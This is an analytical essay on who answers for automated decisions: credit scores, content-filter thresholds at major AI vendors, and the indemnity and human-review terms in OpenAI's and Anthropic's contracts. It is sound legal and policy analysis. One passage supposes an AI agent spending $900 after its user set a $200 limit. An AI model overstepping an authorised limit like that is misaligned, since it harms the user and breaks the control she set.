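In 2025 Austria's data-protection authority ruled on the case of a man who had applied online to Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier. The supplier confirmed his contract and then rejected him about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog, it held both the supplier and the credit agency KSV1870 responsible. It found that KSV1870 had made an automated decision because the supplier relied on its score. KSV1870 may no longer calculate scores about this applicant for automated decisions unless he consents.

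The authority accepted that the supplier's own automated screening was necessary for entering into a contract, so the screening was lawful. KSV1870 couldn't use this exception because it had no contract with the applicant. The authority also found that both companies had told him too little. It could therefore give each company a duty that matched its part in the refusal, instead of choosing between the scorer and its customer.

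Later that month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain its own automated decisions. The company had given boilerplate answers to customers who asked why its software had rejected their credit-card applications.

SCHUFA has since made its side of the process much easier to understand. In March 2026 it introduced a score based on 12 published criteria instead of about 250 data points (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). People can look up their data for free and add up their own points. Someone with no missed payments gets 264 of the 999 points for that, while someone who has settled a debt gets 100 at first and 152 after two years.

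The new score also replaces six industry-specific scores. Previously, consumers saw a general score that differed from those the lenders used. Now everyone sees the same number, but a bank and a phone company still have different profits and losses, so they have to rely more on their own cutoffs to adjust for them. SCHUFA's published criteria don't tell applicants where those cutoffs are, so an applicant can work out that she has 610 points without knowing whether she needs 600 or 650.

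About a quarter of the companies that used the industry scores had switched to the new score by March 2026, and both versions will remain available until the end of 2028. SCHUFA does not calculate the new score for people with unresolved defaults. The Nuremberg judges reasoned that an agency makes no automated decision when it passes on records without a score, so the SCHUFA judgment may not protect some of the people most likely to be refused credit.

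### Who gives the reasons in the United States?

US credit law places its main duties on the creditor. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A bank that applies its own cutoff to a score it bought is plainly a creditor. An agency that only sells the score usually isn't, but it would have more trouble arguing that it isn't a creditor if it also set the cutoff or approved the loans.

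A creditor that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons, even if it cannot interpret its own model. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which job applicants are also using against the hiring-software company Eightfold, separately requires credit agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them. Genicot points out that this duty applies however the lender uses the score. American applicants therefore don't have to prove that a score was decisive to get an explanation of it from the agency.

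But a lender can give the wrong reasons for a refusal. In 2025 Earnest Operations, a private student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending models and rules. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denied. Employees who rejected an application picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at times left out school-related factors that the lending models used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons. When that failed, an employee had to work out the reasons without being able to see how the lending model had reached its result.

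The state also objected to a knockout rule under which Earnest, until June 2023, automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card before considering whether they could repay. Until 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan-default rate at an applicant's college, which the state alleged was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The state said that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

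Earnest alone answered for all this. It had chosen the variables and written the rules, so the case doesn't show how a state would divide responsibility between a lender and an outside vendor. The college default rates came from the US Department of Education, but the Department had measured colleges, and Earnest decided to use the figures to judge individuals. A credit agency has a weaker excuse than the Department, because it produces a score about one person and sells it for use in decisions about that person.

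The case also shows that human judgement is an unreliable safeguard. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model, with no written policy on when they should. According to the state, some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest must now record how it used each prediction, test its knockout rules every year and have methods to ensure its lending models are interpretable. Such records would also help a German court establish how much a score had influenced a lending decision.

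### Models that banks buy

US regulators expect banks to understand the models they buy, but do not require it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, recommends that banks validate a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds its code. It also recommends that banks document, justify and evaluate any customisation. This is sensible, because it asks banks to examine their own settings as well as the vendor's work. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices.

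The guidance offers applicants little protection. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are losses, accounting errors and poor management decisions. If a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, the lost profit may be too small for the bank to notice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model excludes simple fixed rules, so a bank could thoroughly validate a purchased score and never review a knockout rule like Earnest's under the same guidance.

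### Disparate impact after July 2026

Federal credit regulation no longer recognises disparate-impact claims. Regulation B had allowed them since 1977 under an "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, and now interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination. It had received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026).

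Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are working under it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments in that case will run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The courts may decide that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, despite the CFPB's rule. But according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims.

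If the rule survives, lenders will have less reason to ask agencies how their scores affect different groups, and agencies will have less reason to study those effects. Massachusetts based its complaint about the college default rates partly on the federal Act, so a state bringing the same case today would have to dispute the CFPB's reading or rely on its own law. The new rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans.

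Lenders must still give each refused applicant specific reasons. A letter that cites "too many recent credit enquiries" may be accurate and may help her get the next loan. But she can't tell from it whether the lender's cutoff rejects one group twice as often as another, or whether a slightly lower cutoff would have served the lender just as well.

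## Who sets the level of a content filter, and who answers for it?

Content filters divide control between vendor and customer much as credit scores do. The vendor's model scores a message, and the customer decides which scores are too high. Vendors generally tell customers that they, the customers, are responsible for getting this choice right. But the vendor decides what each level covers and what happens if the customer never sets one, and some levels don't do what a careful customer would expect.

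Companies use these filters in two ways. Platforms screen what people post, such as a newspaper's reader comments or a game's player chat. A mistake there removes a post that should have stayed up or exposes readers to abuse. Companies that build products on AI models screen what users type and what the model writes back. If the filter errs, the user gets an error message instead of an answer, or an answer that the company meant to block.

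### From a score to a decision

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, gives an example in which a developer tells a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter scores the model's reply from 0 to 1 in each of four categories. For harassment, it gives a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both of which Google's scale labels "medium". The developer has chosen to block anything rated low or above, so the program receives an empty reply and a code giving safety as the reason.

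Blocking only "medium" and above would have had the same result, while blocking only "high" would have let the reply through. Google defines harassment as abusive comments targeting another individual. The universe isn't an individual, so the reply arguably doesn't belong in the category. The developer can't correct that by changing the level. A looser level lets this reply through, but also everything else the filter rates medium for harassment.

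The result can also depend on whether the customer sets the level through Google's programming interface or its web console. In another of Google's examples, a reply has a negligible probability of being hate speech but a low severity score. If the customer blocks "low and above" through the programming interface, the reply would trip the hate-speech filter, because by default either score is enough. It would not trip the filter at the same level in the console, which uses only probability.

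Platforms often want a third option besides removing a post or displaying it. Suppose a forum removes posts that score above 0.9, sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator, and displays the rest. The stubbed-toe joke scores 0.72, so it goes to a moderator, who approves it. If the forum dismisses its moderators to save money, it has to choose a single cutoff, and it either removes the joke or displays it along with worse posts that have the same score. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its Azure AI Content Safety service recommends keeping people involved, partly to help users whose posts the filter wrongly flagged.

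### Six products and their defaults

Google's Perspective API, one of the best-known comment filters, is closing. It scores text for attributes such as toxicity, insults and threats. The vendor directory entry *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)* lists 18 languages and more than 1,000 partners. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that it will not directly help customers move. Customers will need new thresholds as well as a new filter, because a score of 0.8 from Perspective has no fixed equivalent in other filters.

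OpenAI's moderation service is free and runs only if the customer asks for it. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories. OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four strengths, from none to high, but doesn't give a default. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, by the cloud-management software company Turbot, lists the default in AWS's console as medium for the five categories of harmful content. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, customers can also detect harmful content without acting on it. This lets them see what a level would block before they rely on it.

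Microsoft is the most reluctant of these vendors to let customers switch filters off. Only customers it classes as "managed" may apply for permission, and at present nobody can become one. Within a customer's company, employees need a senior role to create a filter configuration, and administrators can impose minimum controls on the company's projects. But for a single request, a programmer can override the configuration assigned to the model by naming any other existing one.

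Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, used to let customers turn off its safety modes, but they can't on Command R7B, released in late 2024, or on newer models. *Safety Modes* describes a strict mode that avoids all sensitive topics and a "contextual" mode that can discuss them. When asked to explain in gory detail how people died of the plague, the model refuses in strict mode and answers in contextual mode. Cohere sets the mode by adding a written instruction to the model's prompt, not by using a separate filter with scores.

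Google, by contrast, has loosened its default. In July 2024 the default for Gemini blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, and Google did not let people turn the filters off in its web tool for developers. Since Gemini 2.5, the default has been no filter. Google still gives almost the same advice, that the default suits most uses and customers should change it only if their application consistently needs it. A customer that followed this advice and then upgraded to Gemini 2.5 or later went from a medium filter to none. The newer models may well need no filter, since there is little to block if the model declines to write abuse, but the customer would have to test the new model on its own users' requests to find out.

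| Product | Levels | Default | Can the customer turn it off? | What the vendor says about responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw: Perspective | A score per attribute | None; the platform picks a cutoff | Yes, by not using it | No migration support after closure |
| OpenAI: moderation | A flag and scores from 0 to 1 | Off until requested | Yes, by not requesting it | The customer's policy determines what happens |
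| Microsoft: Azure filters | Low, medium or high severity | Blocks medium and high | Only approved managed customers | Customers must make their applications comply with its code of conduct |
| Google: Gemini | Off, block few, some or most | Off since Gemini 2.5 | Yes, except for fixed protections | "The onus is on developers" |
| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | None, low, medium, high | Medium in the console, according to Turbot | Yes | AWS and the customer share responsibility for security |
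| Cohere: Safety Modes | Strict or contextual | Contextual | Only on older models | Customers that host models privately must monitor them |

Some of these statements cover less than they seem to. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* concerns cloud security, such as protecting the infrastructure, and doesn't settle who is to blame for an abusive reply. Google goes further and makes the application's owner responsible for knowing its users and how the application could harm them. That is reasonable if the owner knows its audience, but the owner can't know how well Google's filter recognises hate speech in that audience's slang. The contracts for these products allocate responsibility in more detail.

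Google's fixed floor also covers cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to *Understand and configure safety settings*. Customers can't loosen the filter for any harm the floor covers, so Google can't blame a failure there on a customer's setting.

### Levels that mislead

"High" is the strictest setting on AWS and the loosest filter on Azure. AWS's levels describe the strength of the filter, while Microsoft's describe how severe a message must be before the filter acts. One Microsoft guide correctly explains that the high setting flags only the most severe content, but then mislabels it the "most restrictive setting". Another advises customers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds and then to adjust downward, which would start them with loose filtering.

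Suppose a children's game company chooses "high" because of that label, and a child then receives a bullying message that Azure rates medium. The log will show that the company picked the level, but Microsoft would still deserve much of the blame because the company relied on Microsoft's description. The company would deserve some blame too, since it could have discovered the problem by testing the filter with a few insults.

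Cohere applies contextual mode whenever a customer connects the model to documents or tools, even if the customer has chosen another mode. In a document on its safety practices, Cohere (2025) suggests strict mode for a company that gives its models to a large workforce. If such a company follows that suggestion and its assistant also searches personnel files, its code will specify strict mode but its employees will get contextual mode. Cohere discloses the exception, so a customer that reads the whole guide can plan for it, but an investigator who looked only at the customer's code would be wrong about which mode was in force.

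OpenAI's moderation model can't judge hate or harassment in images, and if a customer submits an image alone, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for those categories. A platform could easily read that score as clearing a hateful cartoon that the model never checked for hate. When a customer requests moderation along with an AI model's reply, the scores arrive only once the full reply is ready, so a chatbot that displays its answer word by word will already have shown any harmful text.

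The effect of a level can also change after the customer has tested it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. A forum that settled on 0.6 in March may be removing different posts by September. Google avoids this by leaving the filter for a released Gemini model unchanged. Customers of Google's Perspective API had no such assurance. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises Google for updating the model without version numbers, and for a measure that rests on one company's definition of toxicity.

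### What the accuracy figures leave out

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. The curve plots precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful messages that are flagged). A perfect model would score 1, and one that guessed at random would score about the share of harmful messages in the test set.

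The model scores 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.790 for hate. Its lowest scores are 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.673 for instructions on self-harm, two categories where a missed message could matter a great deal. These scores are useful for comparing two models on the same test, but each one averages over all thresholds, so a forum owner can't use them to work out how many harmless posts she would lose at a threshold of 0.6. They also cover only text, although customers use the model on images.

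OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 on public data. It reports that the model improved on its predecessor across forty languages but doesn't give figures for each language, so the operators of a Finnish forum can't tell how well the model works in Finnish. OpenAI also warns that the model may treat a sentence differently depending on which group the sentence mentions. To reduce this bias, it trained its models on template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which count as hateful when the subject is an ethnic group and harmless when it is a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier version's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI doesn't report how much bias remains.

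AWS advertises that its safeguards help customers block up to 88% of harmful text and images. This figure means little without the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks at the same strength, since a filter that blocked everything would reach 100%. Microsoft is more honest in declining to give a general figure, because accuracy depends on each customer's data and purpose, and it tells customers to measure accuracy themselves.

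### Should each community choose?

The best reason to let customers set the level is that they disagree, often justifiably, about what is acceptable. In Microsoft's published examples for each severity level, "I hate you! You are so stupid" rates low for hate, so the default lets it through. That would probably suit a football forum but not a primary school. Laws also leave plenty of room for taste, and one vendor shouldn't decide how rude people may be on every website.

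A strict level isn't always the cautious choice. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone whose friend has just died, who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A support forum that chose the strictest level would block messages like this from the people it exists to help. A children's service that chose it to be safe would also cut off children who need help, unless it sent blocked messages to somebody who could respond.

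Language strengthens the case for local control. Microsoft trains and tests its text filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. A Welsh- or Somali-speaking community can see mistakes that nobody at the vendor would notice.

But customers can choose only among the levels the vendor gives them. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide that don't endorse it. Its example at that level is advice to travel to another city and shoot a stranger. The default setting can block both. A company that makes a history tutor can set the violence filter to act only on high-severity content, but then the filter also stops catching the advice on murder. Microsoft also lists history among the safe contexts, so its model may pass many textbook passages even at the default setting. CrimSAFE similarly grouped unlike things in a category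 that mixed traffic accidents with vandalism.

The strongest argument against letting customers set the filter level is that many of them can't tell which level they need. In a developers' forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer using OpenAI's service asks how to choose a threshold for sexual images, and whether a score of 50% means pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". Another developer replies that OpenAI should publish the cutoffs behind its flags, because customers have to guess them.

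Microsoft suggests that customers can start testing with 50 examples per category. Suppose one in 200 posts on a small forum is hateful. Its owner would have to read about 10,000 posts to find 50 hateful ones. If the filter then caught 40 of them, she could conclude only that it probably catches between 67% and 89% of hateful posts. That range is too wide for her to choose between two neighbouring levels, and she would need to repeat the work for threats, sexual content and self-harm. Google also tells developers that they will probably need to build their own test sets with human raters. A large platform can do this work, but a volunteer who runs a small forum in the evenings will keep the default.

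Local control therefore works best when the vendor chooses a sensible default and, like the invented vendor Harrow, shows customers the effect of each level. Microsoft partly does this with a testing tool that includes sample data, but Microsoft's samples may look nothing like what gardeners say to each other.

### When the customer writes the rule

Some newer products let the customer write the rule as well as choose the level. Microsoft lets customers add "custom categories" to its own by writing a definition and supplying examples that do and don't fit it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, depends entirely on the customer's rule. The customer gives the model a written policy and a message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. Customers can download the model and run it on their own computers.

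In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a representative of the forum-software company Discourse says its customers now use an AI feature that sorts posts and adapts to each community's character. One forum owner replies that Gemini Flash 2.0 isn't good enough for his community. He is told that this model is several versions old and that he should try a newer one, which leaves him to choose the model as well as the rule.

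A written rule solves the history tutor's problem, because the company can permit discussion of genocide and forbid advice on killing people. It also lets a small forum start filtering without any labelled posts, though the owner still needs some to check whether the model applies the rule as she meant it.

Responsibility becomes harder to divide, because a wrong decision may come from a vague rule or from a model that misread a clear one. Suppose a local-news forum forbids accusing a named person of a crime unless a court has convicted them, and the model removes a post complaining that the mayor "robbed" drivers with a new parking charge. The owner could show the rule and the post to five moderators. If all five would keep the post, the model is at fault. If they split three to two on another post, which says "everyone knows why the treasurer left", the owner should rewrite the rule before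 blaming the model.

A customer that runs a downloaded model also takes over work that a vendor would otherwise do, such as keeping the model running and noticing when it fails. The vendor is still responsible for how well the model reads policies in general and for its own statements to customers about that, but it can hardly be responsible for a rule it never saw.

### A complaint about a French sentence

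Well-documented disputes over whether a filter's vendor or its customer was at fault are hard to find. Most public disputes are complaints on support forums, which nobody has investigated. For example, in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a Microsoft customer reports that Azure's filter blocked an instruction written in French as sexual content of medium severity. The instruction was to ask each new user whether they prefer the formal or the informal word for "you".

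If the report is accurate, the fault lies with Microsoft's model. French is one of the eight languages in which Microsoft tests its filters, and the sentence has nothing to do with sex. The block is consistent with the default level, which the customer had no obvious reason to change. When a mistake is confirmed, Microsoft suggests trying different severity settings. Here the customer would have to stop blocking medium-severity sexual content, which would also let through graphic descriptions of sex. If a user then complained about such a description, Microsoft could truthfully say that the customer had loosened the filter.

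Microsoft also accepts reports of filtering mistakes, and correcting the model is the better remedy. A customer that wants to show who was at fault should keep the message, its score, and the filter's level and version at the time. Google returns no scores when Gemini's filters are off, so a customer would have to run a harmful reply through the filter again to learn whether a stricter level would have caught it. This works only while Google still offers the same version of the model.

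## What do foundation-model terms make the customer responsible for?

OpenAI and Anthropic make the companies that buy their foundation models responsible for deciding whether a model's answers are good enough for their purpose. Both also require a person to review important decisions about housing, jobs and credit. In return, they promise to pay if someone sues the customer over copyright, but not if a rejected tenant sues the customer for discrimination. In a discrimination suit, OpenAI can also make the customer cover OpenAI's costs.

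Each company divides its rules between a contract, which mostly settles who pays, and a usage policy, which lists what customers must and must not do. OpenAI has a services agreement for businesses, dated May 2025. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add conditions for particular products, and its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect a week later. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Anthropic's latest *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026.

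### Who pays when the model is wrong?

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outputs | The customer is "solely responsible" for using them and for checking their accuracy | The customer must judge whether they suit its use |
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation | None |
| Claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
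| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those related to its inputs or a breach of the usage rules |
| Cap on most other liability | What the customer paid in the past 12 months | The same |
| Human review | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | A qualified person must review high-risk recommendations |

Suppose Linden, the invented screening company that never tested its score, rebuilds its product on one of these models. Linden is now the model vendor's customer as well as the landlords' supplier. A landlord turns down a woman the product ranked low, and she sues both Linden and the vendor for discrimination.

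If the model is OpenAI's, Linden has to defend OpenAI and pay any damages awarded against it, because the claim relates to an application Linden built. The clause makes no exception for faults in OpenAI's model, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to this obligation. OpenAI owes Linden nothing for the same lawsuit, because its own indemnity covers only intellectual property claims.

Anthropic asks less of its customers, who cover claims related to the data they put in or to prohibited uses. Anthropic could argue that the woman's rental application was Linden's data, which would bring her claim under this clause. But neither company has to cover the part of a claim that arises from the other's own violation of the law. If a court held Anthropic liable in its own right, as Mobley's lawyers want a court to do with Workday, Anthropic would have trouble making Linden cover that liability. This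 division is fairer because each company bears the cost of its own wrongdoing.

The cap matters when Linden itself wants compensation. If Linden pays $2,000 a month and a faulty model costs it $150,000 in cancelled contracts, it can generally recover no more than $24,000. It may well recover nothing, because both vendors exclude lost profits from most claims. Vendors have a reasonable case for some cap. A company that charges a few cents per request can't insure every business that builds on its model, and it doesn't know whether a given request is for something trivial or something as serious as an eviction notice. But Linden gets no similar limit on what it may owe OpenAI for the woman's lawsuit, which weakens the vendors' case.

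OpenAI promises that its service will match the documentation. If a guide described a safety setting wrongly, as Microsoft's guides did with the "high" filter level, a customer that relied on the guide could claim breach of contract. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and doesn't promise that the outputs are accurate.

### What does the human reviewer have to do?

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, told customers to check outputs "by utilizing human review as appropriate", which left customers to decide when review was appropriate. OpenAI's usage policies now prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment, credit, insurance and medicine without human review, but they don't define what a review must involve.

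Anthropic does define it. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to evaluate the recommendation, a licence if the law requires one for the work, and the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations covers most of the decisions in the earlier disputes: ranking or rejecting rental applications, screening job candidates, and producing a credit score that lenders use.

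This is a recent expansion. In its previous policy update, Anthropic said the high-risk requirements applied when a model's output was "consumer-facing" and not to dealings between businesses. Linden could have argued that its product was exempt because it gave rankings to landlords and did not interact with tenants. Under the new policy, the requirements apply to anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation. This is a new duty for a company like Linden, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications.

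The property manager who handled Mikhail Arroyo's application wouldn't have met the new standard, because she couldn't open his record to evaluate the result and had almost no discretion to change it. Her employer would have needed to send the file to someone with both access and authority. If CoreLogic's product had run on Claude, Anthropic's model, under these rules, the contract would have required what the instruction to "verify" only recommended.

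But CrimSAFE might not have needed a reviewer, because Anthropic exempts software that applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" when the model exercises no judgement about the individual. Judge Lin drew a similar line between Workday's AI and a spreadsheet. The distinction is a reasonable description of what the model does, but it is less useful for deciding who needs protection. A landlord can automatically apply a harsh rule, such as rejecting anyone ever charged with a crime, but must have someone check the result if it asks the model for a more considered view.

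Anthropic also waives review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for approving a tenant or a borrower. This seems right for tenants at least, since accepting one applicant for a flat means rejecting the others.

### Who checks that anyone reviewed anything?

Anthropic can monitor requests to its models and suspend customers that break its rules. Its contract also requires customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use the service. But Anthropic can't directly see what a leasing office does with a model's output. A request to rank 20 rental applicants looks the same whether a manager will spend an hour on the files or a program will immediately email 19 rejections.

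Linden has nearly the same problem one step further down the chain of contracts. Anthropic's contract requires Linden and its landlords to follow the usage policy when they use the model, so Linden must provide a qualified reviewer or get its landlords to provide one. Linden can write this requirement into its own terms, and the landlord can tick a box. Anthropic then assigns the duty to Linden by contract, Linden assigns it to the landlord the same way, and the landlord assigns it to whoever is at the desk. SafeRent's unchecked voucher certificates work much the same way.

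Anthropic states that the qualified person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of decisions. If the reviewer has time and information, that is an ordinary professional duty. If a landlord gives her 300 rankings a day, spending two minutes on each would take ten hours, and she will start approving them unread. She would then absorb blame for a system she barely controls, as Elish describes. Anthropic's use of the word "meaningfully" gives it grounds to object to this arrangement if it learns of it.

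Applicants could help expose sham reviews, but Anthropic's disclosure rule gives them little information. A landlord must tell a rejected applicant that AI was used, though it doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. The applicant can complain to the landlord about the AI, but would probably need a lawyer to find out which companies supplied it.

### An indemnity that depends on a setting

Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, mentioned earlier, requires customers in some scenarios to keep certain filters on if they want to stay covered. OpenAI attaches a broader condition to its own promise. Suppose a marketing agency uses an OpenAI model to write a leaflet about garden ponds, and a magazine sues because two paragraphs closely match one of its articles. The agency is covered only if it meets several conditions:

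- It used any relevant citation, filtering and safety features that OpenAI provides, and didn't disable or ignore them.
- It neither knew nor should have known that the text was likely to infringe.
- It didn't alter the text or combine it with other companies' products.
- It had the right to use its prompts and any files it used to train the model further.

OpenAI also excludes trademark claims over text used in trade, content that comes from third parties, and beta features.

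If the agency met the conditions, it notifies OpenAI promptly, hands over control of the defence and cooperates. OpenAI then pays the lawyers and any damages, with no cap. If the agency had switched off a relevant filter, it hires its own lawyers and pays the damages. The magazine is owed the same amount in both cases, but a small agency may be unable to pay it.

A customer trying to follow this wording faces three difficulties. First, OpenAI doesn't list which features are relevant, so the agency would have to guess that a filter for violent content has nothing to do with a leaflet about ponds. Second, the condition covers features that a customer "did not use", so a customer that never turned on an optional feature could lose its cover without having disabled anything. Third, the exclusion applies whether or not the feature would have prevented the copying. The services agreement excludes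 some other claims only "to the extent" that they arise from something the customer did, but the filter clause has no such limit, so the agency could lose its cover over a filter that would have let both paragraphs through.

The condition about alterations may deny cover to even more customers. An agency that edits a model's draft has modified it, and most companies combine a model's output with other software before anyone sees it. A court might read the condition more narrowly, but read literally, it could protect a customer who published a draft unchanged and leave one who edited it carefully without cover.

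### Does the condition make customers safer or just move the cost?

It can do both. Suppose a copyright lawsuit costs $500,000, and a customer's chance of facing one each year is 1 in 1,000 with its filter off and 1 in 5,000 with it on. The filter cuts the expected cost of lawsuits from $500 to $100 a year, a saving of $400. The contract determines how much of that saving goes to the customer.

| Who pays for the lawsuit | Customer's expected cost, filter off | Customer's expected cost, filter on | Customer's gain from the filter |
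|---|---|---|---|
| Always the customer | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| Always the vendor | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The vendor, if the filter is on | $500 | $0 | $500 |

The conditional promise gives both the vendor and the customer a reason to be careful. The customer gains $500 by keeping the filter on, and the vendor then bears the remaining $100, which it can reduce by building a better filter. If the vendor always paid, the customer would have no financial reason to put up with a filter that sometimes blocks harmless text. If the customer always paid instead, it would keep the filter, but the vendor would have less reason to improve it.

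The incentive is slightly too strong. A customer whose filter blocks $450 worth of usable text each year would keep it on to save $500, even though the filter prevents only $400 of expected losses. That seems a small loss in exchange for getting both companies to take care.

These benefits depend on the customer knowing which features to keep on. A vendor would get the safer behaviour the clause is meant to encourage if it named the required features and warned customers on screen before they switched one off. If the customer learns about the condition only after the magazine sues, the clause shifts the cost but doesn't change how anyone behaves.

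Anthropic offers this kind of protection without mentioning filters, and its exclusions don't refer to disabled safety features. It covers customers' paid, authorised use, including claims about the model's training data. It excludes claims arising from changes to the outputs, combinations with other companies' technology, and the customer's own inputs. Its usage policy also forbids bypassing guardrails, so a customer that deliberately did so would probably lose its cover. The law-firm note *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* (JD Supra) describes similar exclusions across the industry and adds that users of free versions generally get no such cover.

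This arrangement benefits copyright owners but not tenants or job applicants. Even if Linden kept every safeguard on, hired qualified reviewers and tested its rankings each month, neither vendor would pay anything towards a discrimination claim. Vendors have understandable commercial reasons for treating the two kinds of claim differently. Copyright claims can arise from training data that only the vendor chose, and business customers may refuse to buy without protection against them. A discrimination claim depends much more on what the customer does with the output. But the model can also contribute to discrimination, and under these terms the vendor bears none of the cost, while the customer gains nothing from caution except avoiding lawsuits.

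### What can the customer change?

A customer can shape an OpenAI model's behaviour through instructions, except where the Model Spec's hard rules forbid it. The usage policies add contractual limits. Nothing in the software necessarily stops Linden from telling the model to rank applicants and then sending rejections automatically, though this would breach the policies. A contractual limit protects a tenant only if Linden obeys it or the vendor catches the breach, whereas a limit built into the software protects her even if Linden never reads the contract. Otherwise, the contractual limit matters mainly in the later dispute over who pays, when the vendor can say that it prohibited exactly what Linden did.

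Some rules appear only in the contract because the vendor can't enforce them in software. For example, the vendor can't program a model to detect whether a human will read its answer, so it has to rely on the customer's promise. A contract-only rule looks more like a way to avoid blame when the vendor could easily build the limit into the product and chooses not to.

Some limits that look fixed are negotiable. Anthropic's list of prohibitions applies to all users, but security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards in areas where its software normally blocks requests. Anthropic may also tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners, each limited to an approved use under set conditions. These arrangements let a hospital laboratory do work that would be alarming if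 an unknown user did it. They also mean that the vendor has reviewed and approved the customer, so if the approved use causes harm, the vendor can hardly claim it didn't know about that use.

OpenAI takes less responsibility when customers configure a product without asking it first. Users can build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and each builder is "solely responsible" towards OpenAI for its configurations and any output based on them. Suppose a landlord uploads its standard lease, which requires 60 days' notice, and instructs its GPT to answer tenants' questions from it. The GPT tells a tenant that the notice period is 30 days. The instruction was clear and the lease was correct, so the model caused the error. The terms still make the landlord responsible, because the output was based on its material.

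OpenAI's rules for features that act on a user's behalf similarly make the user responsible for what the software does, including purchases. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give it, and must provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. Holding the user responsible is fair if she gave the program an unlimited credit card, but much less fair if she set a $200 limit and the program spent $900. OpenAI's wording doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

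### Can customers do what the terms ask?

The most serious criticism of these terms is that they require customers to evaluate a model without access to its training data or the vendor's test results. Vendors reasonably reply that only the customer sees how it uses the model's answers. Each argument is valid for some of the duties.

Linden can check whether the model suits its purpose. It can run the model on past applications from tenants whose payment records it knows and count the mistakes. It needs no training data for this, and the vendor couldn't easily run the test itself. Vendors have also promised to limit how they use customers' data. Anthropic may not train on it, and OpenAI won't use it to develop its services unless the customer agrees. These promises, which customers want, make it harder for a vendor to learn that its model works badly for tenants in one city.

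Differences between groups are harder for Linden to detect. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 8% of reliable tenants in one group and 12% in another. Linden would need the records of about 880 reliable tenants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test. It would also need to know which group each tenant belonged to. A start-up in its first year won't have that many records, though a large property manager might. A vendor with a good general test of how its model treats different groups could spare thousands of customers from having to run their own.

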